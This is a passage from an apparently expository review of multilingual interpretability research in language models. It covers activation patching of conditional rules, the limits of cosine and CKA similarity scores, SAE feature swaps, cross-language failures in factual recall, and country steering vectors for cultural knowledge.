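Some of this consistency follows from the design, because the researchers chose concept heads that were consistent across these same three formats. A more convincing test used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation. A concept vector from English antonyms moved the model towards the *Spanish* antonym, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). The vector therefore represents antonyms in general, and the prompt determines the language. However, the effects were smaller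 than in the original test, and all three languages are European.

### Rules with a condition

A prompt can also state a rule outright. In *Test, then Route*, posted in August 2026, Thavarasa and Sukumar studied rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". To follow such a rule, the model has to test the condition and then choose the right word. They examined whether these are separate steps inside the model, and whether they work similarly in different languages.

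Under the original rule, a true condition always means "dog", so the two are difficult to separate. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated them by swapping the words in the rule, which gives four kinds of prompt.

| Rule | Number | Condition | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 | True | dog |
| Standard | 3 | False | cat |
| Swapped | 7 | True | cat |
| Swapped | 3 | False | dog |

They took the residual stream at the last token of each of the other prompts and patched it into a run on the first. The third prompt is the most informative. If the patched layer holds the *condition*, the patch brings in "true", the standard rule still applies, and the answer stays "dog". If the layer holds the *answer*, the patch brings in "cat". Patching from the fourth prompt gives "cat" if the layer holds the condition and "dog" if it holds the answer.

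The experiment ran Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B on the same 250 items in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. Native speakers checked the translated rules, and the models followed them correctly in at least 92.6% of cases.

In Gemma 3 4B, the change from condition to answer was abrupt. In English, patching the third prompt at layer 22 never changed the answer, but at layer 23 it did 99% of the time. Of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, 17 met the preset criterion for a separate representation of the condition. The exception, Qwen in Tamil, scored 0.57, below the threshold of 0.6, but passed at a slightly earlier layer. Within each Gemma model, the condition appeared at nearly the same depth in every language, but in Qwen the chosen layers ranged from 23 to 27.

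These patches were between two Tamil prompts or two Hindi prompts. They show that the model tests the condition at a similar stage in each language, but they don't show that a "true" patched from an English prompt would work in a Tamil one.

Thavarasa and Sukumar did test the second step across languages. They used a form of distributed alignment search to learn directions that switch the answer between "dog" and "cat" in English. These worked on every held-out English prompt in all three models. The same directions worked at most 1.3% of the time on a rule with "fox" and "owl". Training them on two pairs of words at once didn't help with "fox" and "owl". Without this check, the researchers would have concluded that they had found a general mechanism for choosing between two answers.

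In Gemma 3 4B, the only model tested this way, the English directions for "dog" and "cat" also worked in 97% to 100% of cases in Tamil and 99% in Chinese. The words "dog" and "cat" stayed in English in every version of the prompt, and only the text around them changed. The result therefore shows causal transfer only when the instructions change language and the answer tokens stay the same. A fully translated rule would use new answer words, such as *perro* and *gato* in Spanish, and the failure with "fox" and "owl" suggests that the English directions might not work on them.

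## How far similarity scores can be trusted

Function vectors from two formats can look unrelated even when patching works between those formats. Yet many claims about shared representations rely on similarity scores, each a single number computed from a model's activations in two languages. The Jaccard index compares lists of active features. Cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the activation vectors themselves, and both can be high for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

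### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so doubling one of the vectors doesn't change the score. It also doesn't depend on which parts of a vector the model uses, so two vectors can score close to 1 and still differ in the small component that determines the next word.

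Cosine similarity can also mislead because activations are anisotropic, meaning that they are spread unevenly over the possible directions and often all point roughly the same way. Suppose the first number in a vector is large for every text, and only the second depends on the meaning. An English sentence gives (10, 1) and an unrelated Spanish sentence gives (10, −1). Their dot product is 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. If we subtract their mean, (10, 0), the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1.

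The score of −1 is partly an artefact, because subtracting the mean of any two different vectors from each of them makes them exact opposites. In practice, researchers subtract a mean taken over thousands of texts, and two unrelated sentences can then score anywhere from −1 to 1.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in GPT-2 as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A similarity score therefore means little without a baseline from the same layer. If random words average 0.99, a score of 0.95 for one word in two contexts means its two vectors are *less* alike than those of random words typically are.

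Subtracting the mean doesn't always solve the problem, because activations may also vary enormously along one or two directions, and that variation survives the subtraction. For example, if some texts lie near 50 in one dimension and others near −50, the overall mean can be zero, but (50, 1) and (50, −1) still have a cosine above 0.99. *IsoScore* (2021) criticises an earlier claim that subtracting the mean makes activations more uniform, because the measure behind that claim is close to 1 for any data with a mean of zero. It also disputes the claim that anisotropic activations must form a narrow cone.

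### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares two whole sets of sentences. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. For each language, one calculates the dot product between every pair of sentences, which gives a table of which sentences the model treats as alike. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

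CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X has one row for each English sentence, and Y has the translations in the same order. Both have the average of each column subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

CKA ignores overall scale and rotation. In this invented example, the Spanish vectors are the English ones turned by 90 degrees.

| Sentence | English | Spanish |
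|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

A perfect CKA score can coexist with a complete failure of causal transfer. Suppose a model represents four sentences in two dimensions. In English, sentences A and B lie on the horizontal axis, which separates A's plural subject from B's singular one, and C and D lie on the vertical axis. In Spanish, the two axes are swapped. The dot products between the sentences are the same in both languages, so CKA is 1, although the cosine between each sentence and its translation is 0. Adding the English number direction to a Spanish sentence would change whatever separates C from D and leave number unchanged.

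Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that ignores rotation because they were comparing separately trained networks, whose neurons don't line up. Ignoring rotation is a drawback when comparing languages within one model, because the later layers apply the same weights to the residual stream in every language, so a rotation can change what they compute.

CKA also gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose a model represents two unrelated properties, topic and grammatical number, and the standard deviation of its activations is three times as large for topic as for number. If English and Spanish agree perfectly on topic and not at all on number, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99.

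### Four scores and 21 models

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, September 2026) compared CKA with three other scores, using 1,012 sentences in English and nine other languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish). The comparison covered 21 base models from five families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3), with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters.

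- *Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC)* takes each neuron in turn and correlates its activations on the sentences in one language with those on the translations. It then averages the correlations, ignoring their signs.
- *Dominance per token (λ)* keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation and fits a bell-shaped cloud to each language's tokens. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
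- *Interlingual local overlap (ILO)* finds the five nearest neighbours of each token by cosine similarity. It combines the share of tokens with at least three other languages among their neighbours and the share of other languages that appear in any neighbourhood at all.

To find out which score is informative, the researchers trained each model further on five tasks in English, including reading comprehension and topic classification, then tested it in the other languages. This measures "cross-lingual transfer" in the usual sense, meaning performance across languages rather than causal transfer. The table shows how well each score predicted this performance.

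| Score | Rank correlation with transfer | Without OPT | Tasks with a significant correlation | Significance within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | p = 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 | p = 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.66 | 2 of 5 | p = 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 | p = 0.93 |

The last column is the hardest test because model families differ in their training data and design. A score could predict transfer across families just by separating Qwen models from OPT models, which were trained almost entirely on English. Only ILO also predicted transfer among models of the same family. Controlling for model size made little difference to the results for ILO, ANC or λ.

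The failure of λ is the best explained. XGLM-4.5B and the mostly English OPT-6.7B both had a λ of 0.03, although XGLM transferred much better (0.55 against 0.41). In every model with a high λ, two directions were enough to cover 98% of the variation at the layer where λ peaked, so the method discarded all the others. The languages look thoroughly mixed at these layers only because the method discards the directions that separate them. When Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a text at these layers, the probes did no better than chance with the two directions that λ keeps, but were 96% to 99% accurate with the ones it discards.

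The explanation for CKA is less convincing. CKA scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73, even though the models differ greatly in how multilingual they are. Holmström and colleagues attribute this narrow range to a direction that all activations share, but their formula subtracts the average first, which removes a common offset. A few directions with very large variation could still dominate the score, as in the topic example, though variation in OPT and XGLM is not as concentrated.

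Their conclusion that CKA shows no association at any level is also too strong. When they compared languages within one model, CKA between a language and English predicted how well the model performed in that language. The median correlation was 0.47, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 21 models. ANC reached 0.77 and ILO 0.68. So CKA did not help rank models, but it was moderately informative about which languages a given model aligns with English, which is closer to the question of whether an English finding will hold in Turkish.

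Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the main score, reported with two checks for anisotropy: the number of directions needed to cover most of the variation, and the average cosine between random activations. They don't present ILO as a validated measure of sharing, and there are good reasons for caution. In the XGLM family, the largest model transferred best but had the lowest ILO. Anisotropy can also affect ILO. Subtracting the mean changed the token version by at most 0.010, but changed a version based on whole sentences by up to 0.127. The nine languages are all fairly well represented in training data, so the ranking of the scores may not hold for languages with little data.

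Anisotropy itself doesn't seem to harm a model. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best and were among the most anisotropic.

### Raising the score without changing the model

If similarity scores measure how interchangeable features are, raising the score should make it safer to swap features between languages. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, written for the mechanistic interpretability workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. Five models attempted school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 of the original 250.

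They trained two SAEs at each of 78 layers. The first only had to reconstruct the model's activations. The second, called GI-SAE, also had to produce similar features for activations from the same problem. Its extra loss for each activation was:

loss = −log(S_same / S_all)

S_all sums an activation's similarity to all the others in the batch, and S_same sums its similarity to only those from the same problem. Neither SAE alters the model, so any difference between their scores comes from the SAEs, not from how the model handles languages.

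The swap works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream from, say, the German and French solutions to one problem, at the same distance from the end, and pass both through the SAE.
2. Find the features active in both, and replace their German strengths with the French ones.
3. Turn the features back into a residual stream vector, add whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and let the model continue the German run.
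4. Measure how much the probabilities of the next token change at the end of the reasoning. The measure, KL divergence, is 0 if nothing changes.

Bogdanov and Huang divided the result by the number of swapped features. GI-SAE "wins" at a layer if its swaps are less disruptive per feature than the ordinary SAE's.

| Model | Active features shared, ordinary SAE | Active features shared, GI-SAE | Gain in CKA | Layers won by GI-SAE |
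|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

CKA rose at nearly every layer, which is unsurprising for an SAE trained to make features similar. The gain did not predict the effect of the swaps. Llama had the largest gain, but the swaps became less disruptive at fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, they became more disruptive at every layer.

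Even the Qwen result is weaker than 25 wins out of 25 suggests, because the score divides total disruption by the number of shared features, and GI-SAE has more of them. At layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the number of shared features rose from about 21 to 52 while the disruption per feature fell from 0.0170 to 0.0109, so the total disruption rose from about 0.36 to 0.57. By the same rough calculation, it rose in 6 of the 25 Qwen layers. Dividing is reasonable because swapping more features should disrupt the model more, but a win doesn't always mean that swapping the whole set of shared features disrupts the model less.

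Gemma's very high sharing may be partly a product of anisotropy. Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on standardised activations, with the average subtracted, but ran the main swaps on raw activations, which still contain the common offset. An offset present in every text could activate the same features in every language. When they repeated the swaps with standardised activations at a few layers, both Qwen results held, but three of the four results for Llama and Phi reversed. The one Gemma layer they tried produced no valid swaps. One possible reason is a lack of shared features, since the method skips a swap when there are none, but the researchers draw no conclusion from this.

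It's also unclear how much of the shared material is reasoning. Of the most consistently shared features that the researchers inspected, most responded to punctuation near the answer. Taking the French values from a different maths problem usually caused more disruption than taking them from the same problem, as expected if the features carried information about the problem, but the difference was sometimes small (0.0032 against 0.0026 per feature at layer 24 of Qwen3-1.7B, with GI-SAE). A swap also counts as successful if it changes nothing, so features that hardly affect the output, like most of the recurring translation features in Gemma 2, would pass too.

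### What a high or low score supports

A CKA of 0.9 between English and Turkish at one layer of a model should first be compared with the score after shuffling the Turkish sentences so that they no longer match the English ones. If the shuffled score is much lower, the model arranges these sentences in a similar way in both languages. A high cosine between translations, well above that between unrelated sentences, supports the slightly different claim that their vectors point in similar directions. Either result is a good reason to try an English intervention in Turkish, but doesn't show that the intervention will work or that the same heads produce the similar representations in both languages.

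A low score supports even weaker conclusions than a high one. It shows only that the languages differ in what the score measures, at that layer and with that tool. For example, XGLM-4.5B had a λ of only 0.03 but a higher ILO than any BLOOM model. A low score is more informative if the same method gives a high score where representations are almost certainly shared, such as between an English sentence and its paraphrase. If it gives a low score there too, the method is probably at fault, and its low score for a language such as Turkish is not evidence about that language.

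## Factual questions that succeed in one language and fail in another

A model can represent a question in much the same way in English and Italian and still answer it correctly only in English. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. The models often failed to recall a fact in one language that they could state in another. If languages share the circuits that recall facts, there are three main possible explanations for these failures.

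- *The fact is missing.* The model never learned it, or learned it in a form that only English questions can use.
- *The model stores the fact but doesn't reach it.* The Italian question fails to bring the right components into play.
- *The model finds the answer and then loses it.* The middle layers represent the right answer, but the last layers turn it into the wrong Italian word.

Some failures probably occur because the model hasn't learned the fact in that language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appeared in a model's training text, the more reliably the model recalled it in a given language. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that appeared more than 1,000 times.

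A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded within one language. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found that two older models often completed paraphrases of the same English statement differently. The models were even less consistent in the 45 other languages tested. Some of the mismatch between answers in English and Italian might therefore also appear between two wordings of the English question, so a fair comparison needs several wordings in each language.

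### How much of recall is shared

Earlier work described three steps by which English models complete "The capital of France is". The model gathers information about France at the word "France", passes the relation ("capital of") and the subject to the last token, and extracts "Paris" there, mainly with attention heads. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) looked for these steps in three multilingual models (XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5), using English and ten other languages.

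In the paper's most informative experiment, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of an English prompt into a prompt in another language, one layer at a time. The patch often produced an answer that belonged to neither prompt.

| English prompt | Spanish prompt | Answer after the patch | What the patch carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital is | *El idioma oficial de Francia es* ("The official language of France is") | *París* | The relation, but not yet the output language |
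| France's capital is | *La capital de Alemania es* ("The capital of Germany is") | "Berlin" instead of *Berlín* | The relation and the output language, but not yet the answer |

This is causal transfer, because a relation taken from an English prompt worked on a subject from a Spanish prompt. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token received the relation, then the output language, then the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time. Dumas and colleagues had found that Llama 2 determines the output language before the concept when it translates. The two results are compatible, since the language comes before the answer in both.

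The extraction step varied more across languages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, it relied mainly on attention in English, as in the earlier English models, but on feed-forward layers in most other languages. A researcher who knew only the English result would look for the step in the wrong components when studying those languages.

Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models recalled correctly, so their results can't explain why recall fails. EuroLLM completed 2,332 English prompts correctly but only 42 Japanese ones, so they left Japanese out of their analysis of that model. These counts also depend on how many of the test sentences end with the answer.

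### Answers that go wrong in the last layers

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied failures. They wrote questions about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and tested Llama 2 7B on 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M on 7. They compared questions that a model answered correctly in both English and another language with questions it answered correctly only in English. This selection excludes facts the model doesn't know in any language.

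The logit lens can be used to follow the rank of the right answer through a model's layers. In Llama 2, the right word in the target language and its English equivalent both began to rise in rank at about layer 12. From layer 28, the English word fell while the target-language word kept rising.

When the model answered incorrectly, the right answer still rose in rank through the middle layers, much as it did when the model answered correctly, but a wrong answer overtook it in the last layers. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers and then wrote 多伦多 ("Toronto"). The model seems to have lost the right answer while converting it into Chinese. However, the published ranks are averages over many failures, so they don't show how many failures followed this pattern.

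As a test, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a simple linear function:

final vector ≈ W · (vector at layer 30) + b

They estimated W and b separately for each language, using 25 correctly answered questions for each type of fact. The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, where it started at layer 21.

These gains show that the last layers cause some of the errors. But the shortcut reduced the total number of errors by only about 16% in Llama 2 and 15% in BLOOM, which only modestly supports the claim that conversion is the main point of failure. Conversion could cause a larger share of the errors than these figures suggest, because the linear function may introduce new errors, and in Llama 2 it is applied only after the shift to the target language has begun.

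The two studies seem to disagree about whether the model finds the answer before or after it accounts for the output language. As with translation, both can be right if the model encodes the output language early and uses it late. Their measures also differ. Fierro and colleagues counted an extraction only when a component's top word matched the model's final answer, so they would have missed an answer that first appeared as an English word.

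### Two-step questions

A question that requires two facts gives a model more chances to fail. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" In English, the model identified the actress's country as the United States and then its capital as Washington. In Italian, it identified the country as Canada and answered "Toronto", which isn't Canada's capital, so both steps failed.

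The researchers translated 82,020 such questions into Japanese, Chinese, Arabic, Polish, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Italian. To find the important heads and neurons, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching:

estimated effect = gradient × (activation in correct run − activation in incorrect run)

The gradient measures how much the preference for the right answer changes when a component's activation changes slightly. If the gradient is 0.2 and the activations differ by 3, the estimated effect is 0.6, on a scale where 1 would restore the right answer completely. This estimate avoids a separate run for every component, but it can be wrong if the true effect isn't proportional to the change in activation.

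English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic shared seven of their ten most important attention heads. They also shared many important neurons, including one for the United States and one for Washington. Ablating the top 40 heads or the top 50 neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while ablating random ones had little effect.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model stores the facts in shared neurons, but that the shared heads fail to retrieve those facts in some languages. In the Anna Faris example, one head picks up the output of neurons for America when the prompt is in English, but of neurons for Canada when it is in Italian. When the researchers amplified the America neurons during the Italian run, the model answered "Washington".

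That intervention shows that the second step works in Italian once the model has the right country, but it doesn't show that the head caused the error, because it supplies the result of the first step from outside. The model may already have retrieved the wrong country before the head acted, in which case the head passed it on correctly. A more direct test would give the head its English attention pattern during the Italian run and leave the neurons unchanged.

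### Tuning only the important heads

If the heads cause the failures, retraining them should fix the problem. Sun and colleagues tuned the 40 most important heads, which hold less than 2% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 Japanese questions. They also reported a "Bottom-100" comparison, presumably using the 100 lowest-scoring heads. The table shows accuracy on new questions.

| Language | Before | Top 40 heads | Bottom 100 heads |
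|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.0% | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Japanese | 10.0% | 20.3% | 17.1% |
| Chinese | 19.4% | 21.2% | 20.3% |
| Arabic | 11.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Polish | 11.9% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Hebrew | 8.8% | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Vietnamese | 18.2% | 21.4% | 20.3% |
| Italian | 20.0% | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Average | 15.3% | 18.6% | 17.6% |

Tuning the 40 heads raised accuracy in every language, including those not used in training. Retraining the whole model raised Japanese accuracy slightly more, to 22.4%, but lowered English accuracy to 12.3%. It also lowered general benchmark scores by an average of 24.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for the 40 heads. The researchers repeated the tuning with each of the other six languages, and accuracy again rose in every language.

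The repair is much weaker as evidence for the diagnosis. Tuning the low-ranked heads also produced about two thirds of the average gain. English gained 4.4 points, more than any other language that wasn't used in training, although the English route was supposed to be the one that already worked. As a result, the gap between English and the six other untrained languages grew from 8.1 to 10.5 points. Part of the training may simply have taught the model to handle two-step questions. Tuning the same heads on English questions alone would test this, because an improvement in Japanese could not then come from correcting Japanese routes.

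Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, ran a fuller set of controls on a different task. They found the circuit of heads that Llama-3.2-1B uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, then tuned those heads for four related languages, including Javanese. Ablating the circuit cut Indonesian accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for random heads outside it. Tuning the circuit raised average accuracy in the four languages from 49.8% to 54.4%, but tuning the random heads raised it almost as much, to 53.6%. In the 3B version of the model, tuning either set worked equally well. Heads that contribute little to a task can evidently learn to help with it, so an improvement after tuning doesn't prove that the tuned heads caused the original poor performance.

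### Whether alignment with English predicts success

The previous studies compare averages over many questions. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, asked whether a model does better on the individual questions that it represents more like their English versions. They used multiple-choice tests of reading comprehension and common sense, so their results are more about understanding than recalling facts.

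In the basic measure, each question is a story with two possible endings, and the story with each ending has an English and a French version. The question counts as aligned if each English version has a higher cosine similarity to its own translation than to the French version with the other ending. Comparing similarities reduces the effect of anisotropy. A stricter measure also requires the translations to be more alike than the two endings within one language. Another compares each story with all the other stories in the test.

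In Llama 3.1 8B, questions that the model answered correctly in both languages were usually more aligned than those it answered correctly only in English. This held for 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and measure, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. The results also aren't independent, because the three measures use the same questions. Alignment is thus associated with success, but it is far from predicting which questions will fail. On the Hindi stories, 93% of questions passed the basic measure at one middle layer, so that measure could do little there to distinguish successes from failures.

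Patching gave stronger evidence on 148 reading questions that Llama answered correctly in English but not in Italian. When the researchers copied the English residual stream into the Italian run at layer 14, at the second-to-last token, the model chose the right answer 69% of the time. A patch from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter corrected only about 28%, so most of the effect came from the content of the question.

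By layer 14, then, the English run contained something useful that the Italian run lacked. It may have been a better representation of the text or a conclusion already drawn from it, and the patch doesn't show which. The model only had to choose a letter from A to D, and the letters were the same in every language, so these failures can't come from an inability to write the answer in Italian and must arise before any conversion to the output language. Ravisankar and colleagues also warn that pushing a model towards its English representations could erase valuable local knowledge.

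### The same answer with different reasoning

A model that answers a question correctly in two languages may have reached the answer in different ways. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning that six large models wrote out in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, using only pairs in which both solutions were correct.

The researchers divided each solution into steps, matched every step with the most similar one in the other language, and combined the similarities into a score. A score of 0 corresponds to unrelated sentences and 1 to a sentence and its machine translation. Average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the model and the test. The order of the steps also often differed between the two languages.

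Some difference is normal even within one language. As a control, the researchers reworded about 100 questions from each test in English and gave them to two of the models. For 272 of 337 questions, the two English solutions were more similar to each other than the English solution was to those in other languages, by an average of 0.09. Changing the language therefore altered the reasoning more than changing the wording did, but the extra difference was fairly small.

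Cosine similarity between whole solutions averaged 0.77 to 0.86, which hid much of this variation. Bilingual readers judged whether the reasoning was equivalent in 60 English–Chinese pairs and 60 English–Spanish pairs. Their judgements correlated with the step-by-step score (0.37 and 0.44) but hardly at all with the whole-text score.

The study examined only the visible text, and a model's written reasoning need not match the computation behind its answer. The same internal components could produce two different explanations, and different components could produce similar ones, so the result isn't evidence against shared circuits. But anyone who checks a model by reading its reasoning may see different evidence for the same answer in Arabic and in English.

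### Testing location and reliability separately

Qwen relies on many of the same attention heads for two-step questions in English and Japanese, yet before tuning it answered 23% of them correctly in English and 10% in Japanese. Overlap in heads shows where a computation takes place in each language but doesn't measure how often it produces the right answer.

Suppose that one head passes on the right country in 90 of 100 English questions and in 50 of 100 Japanese ones. A researcher who studied only the correct answers would find the head doing the same job in both languages and miss the difference in reliability. To measure that difference, the researcher has to include the questions the model gets wrong and count how often the head passes on the right country in each language.

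We can then sort the incorrect answers by where they went wrong. If the right country never becomes active in the Japanese run, the model either lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it, and patching from a successful English run can help tell which. If the right country is active but the head passes on another, the error is in the head. If the right capital appears in the middle layers but the model writes a different one, the error occurred when converting the answer into the output language. One model could fail in all of these ways, in different proportions in each language, so a repair that works for Japanese might do little for Hebrew.

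## Cultural knowledge and norms

In tests of grammar, meaning and script, researchers usually look for something that stays the same when the language changes. With a cultural question, an answer that stays the same may be wrong. Paris is the capital of France whatever language the question is in, but what people eat at a wedding depends on where the wedding is.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange" when they asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japan.

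The model therefore stores the fact, but the language of the prompt doesn't select it. The example leaves open a third question, whether the mechanism that selects facts about Japan also selects facts about Turkey or Mexico. Each of the three questions needs separate evidence.

Norms add a further difficulty because people in the same country disagree about them. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with nationally representative surveys. By default, the models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the more recent models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. The study compared only the models' output, so it can't show what changes inside them.

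### Stating the country or leaving it out

Veselovsky and colleagues tested seven models with nearly 12,000 questions about subjects such as names, cities, food and customs. Each question had two options, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh, with the roles reversed in the American questions. For example, a model had to say whether the user more likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul. The researchers asked each question in English and in the country's main language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

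They define a gap between two of these conditions:

gap = P(local answer | English, country stated) − P(local answer | local language, no country stated)

The gap usually exceeded 10 percentage points. It was 35 points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in the 27B version, and it reached 68 for Bengali in Aya 8B. But the formula for the gap changes the language and the country statement together, so poor comprehension of Bengali would also produce a large gap. Putting a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that the models often have the knowledge but lack a cue to use it.

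Not using language as a cue to the user's country isn't always a mistake. A French speaker may live in Senegal or Quebec, but only the answer for France counts as local in the benchmark. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when no country was stated, which seems reasonable.

### Steering towards a country

Veselovsky and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another to find where Gemma 2 9B uses the cultural cue. In one version, the source was a Russian translation of the English target. In the other, both prompts were in the same language and only the source stated a country. The options were labelled A and B in the source and 1 and 2 in the target, so the model would write a letter if the patch carried the finished answer and a number if it carried something earlier.

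In both versions, the probability of the number for the local option rose at about layer 23 and fell at about layer 30. The effect was weaker when only the language supplied the cue. The researchers take the matching layers as a sign of a common mechanism, but different heads could write to the same layers. The patch might also simply carry "choose the second option" rather than anything about Russia, because the source and target in the paper's example list the names in the same order. Reversing the order in the target would rule this out.

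The steering experiment is better evidence because it shows causal transfer. The researchers made a steering vector for each country from the difference in activations between prompts that stated the country and the same prompts without it. Vectors from English prompts also made answers in the other languages more local.

A vector can make the model choose the local answer in a two-option test just by steering it away from the American one. The researchers therefore ran a second test with one option from each of the five countries, so guessing would score 20%. They also tried a "universal" vector, the average of the vectors for the other countries. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended country.

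| Country | No country stated | Country's own vector | Average of other countries' vectors | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| France | 23.3 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 52.6 | 44.1 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 59.6 | 37.1 | 84.8 |

The model stores most of these facts (last column) but is poor at choosing the right one from the prompt's language alone (first column). The universal vector bears on the third question. For Russia, vectors from other countries worked about as well as the Russian one, perhaps because they made the model rely more on what the prompt's language implies about location. In the two-option test, the universal vector worked best for the United States when subtracted rather than added, which fits the suspicion that adding it mainly works against American answers.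 With five options, however, adding it raised the share of American answers, so that can't be its only effect.

These gains may be somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best layer and strength for each country from a range of settings. Results for France hardly changed with either vector. The gains also depended on the subject. In the two-option test, a vector derived only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%, but on CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs and daily life, the rise was only from 75% to 77%. The evidence for the method is therefore much stronger for linking names and cities to countries than for norms.

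The researchers also added each country's vector while the model answered open-ended requests in English. When the request was for a traditional dance, the French vector produced a description of the cancan and the Russian vector produced one of the khorovod. The Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the output located in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The vector for Bangladesh produced a dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These are single examples, but they suggest that a vector named after a country may represent a wider region.

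Stating the country also made the stories that Gemma 2 9B wrote from one prompt more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated texts written with a stated country as more stereotypical than steered texts in every language except French.

### Neurons that respond to cultural texts

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to subtract the effect of language from the comparison. They collected 85.2 million tokens of text about six cultures, which they labelled English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The texts include proverbs, poems, survey statements about values, and examples of slang and politeness.

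They began with the entropy method for finding language-specific neurons and applied it twice, to Wikipedia in each language and then to the cultural texts. Both times, they kept the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in a few languages or cultures. They then removed the language neurons from the culture neurons:

pure Danish-culture neurons = Danish-culture neurons − Danish-language neurons

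On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting these to zero raised perplexity about 76% as much as setting all the culture neurons to zero. Perplexity rose mainly on texts from the same culture, and setting random neurons to zero had a negligible effect. The results were similar in Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

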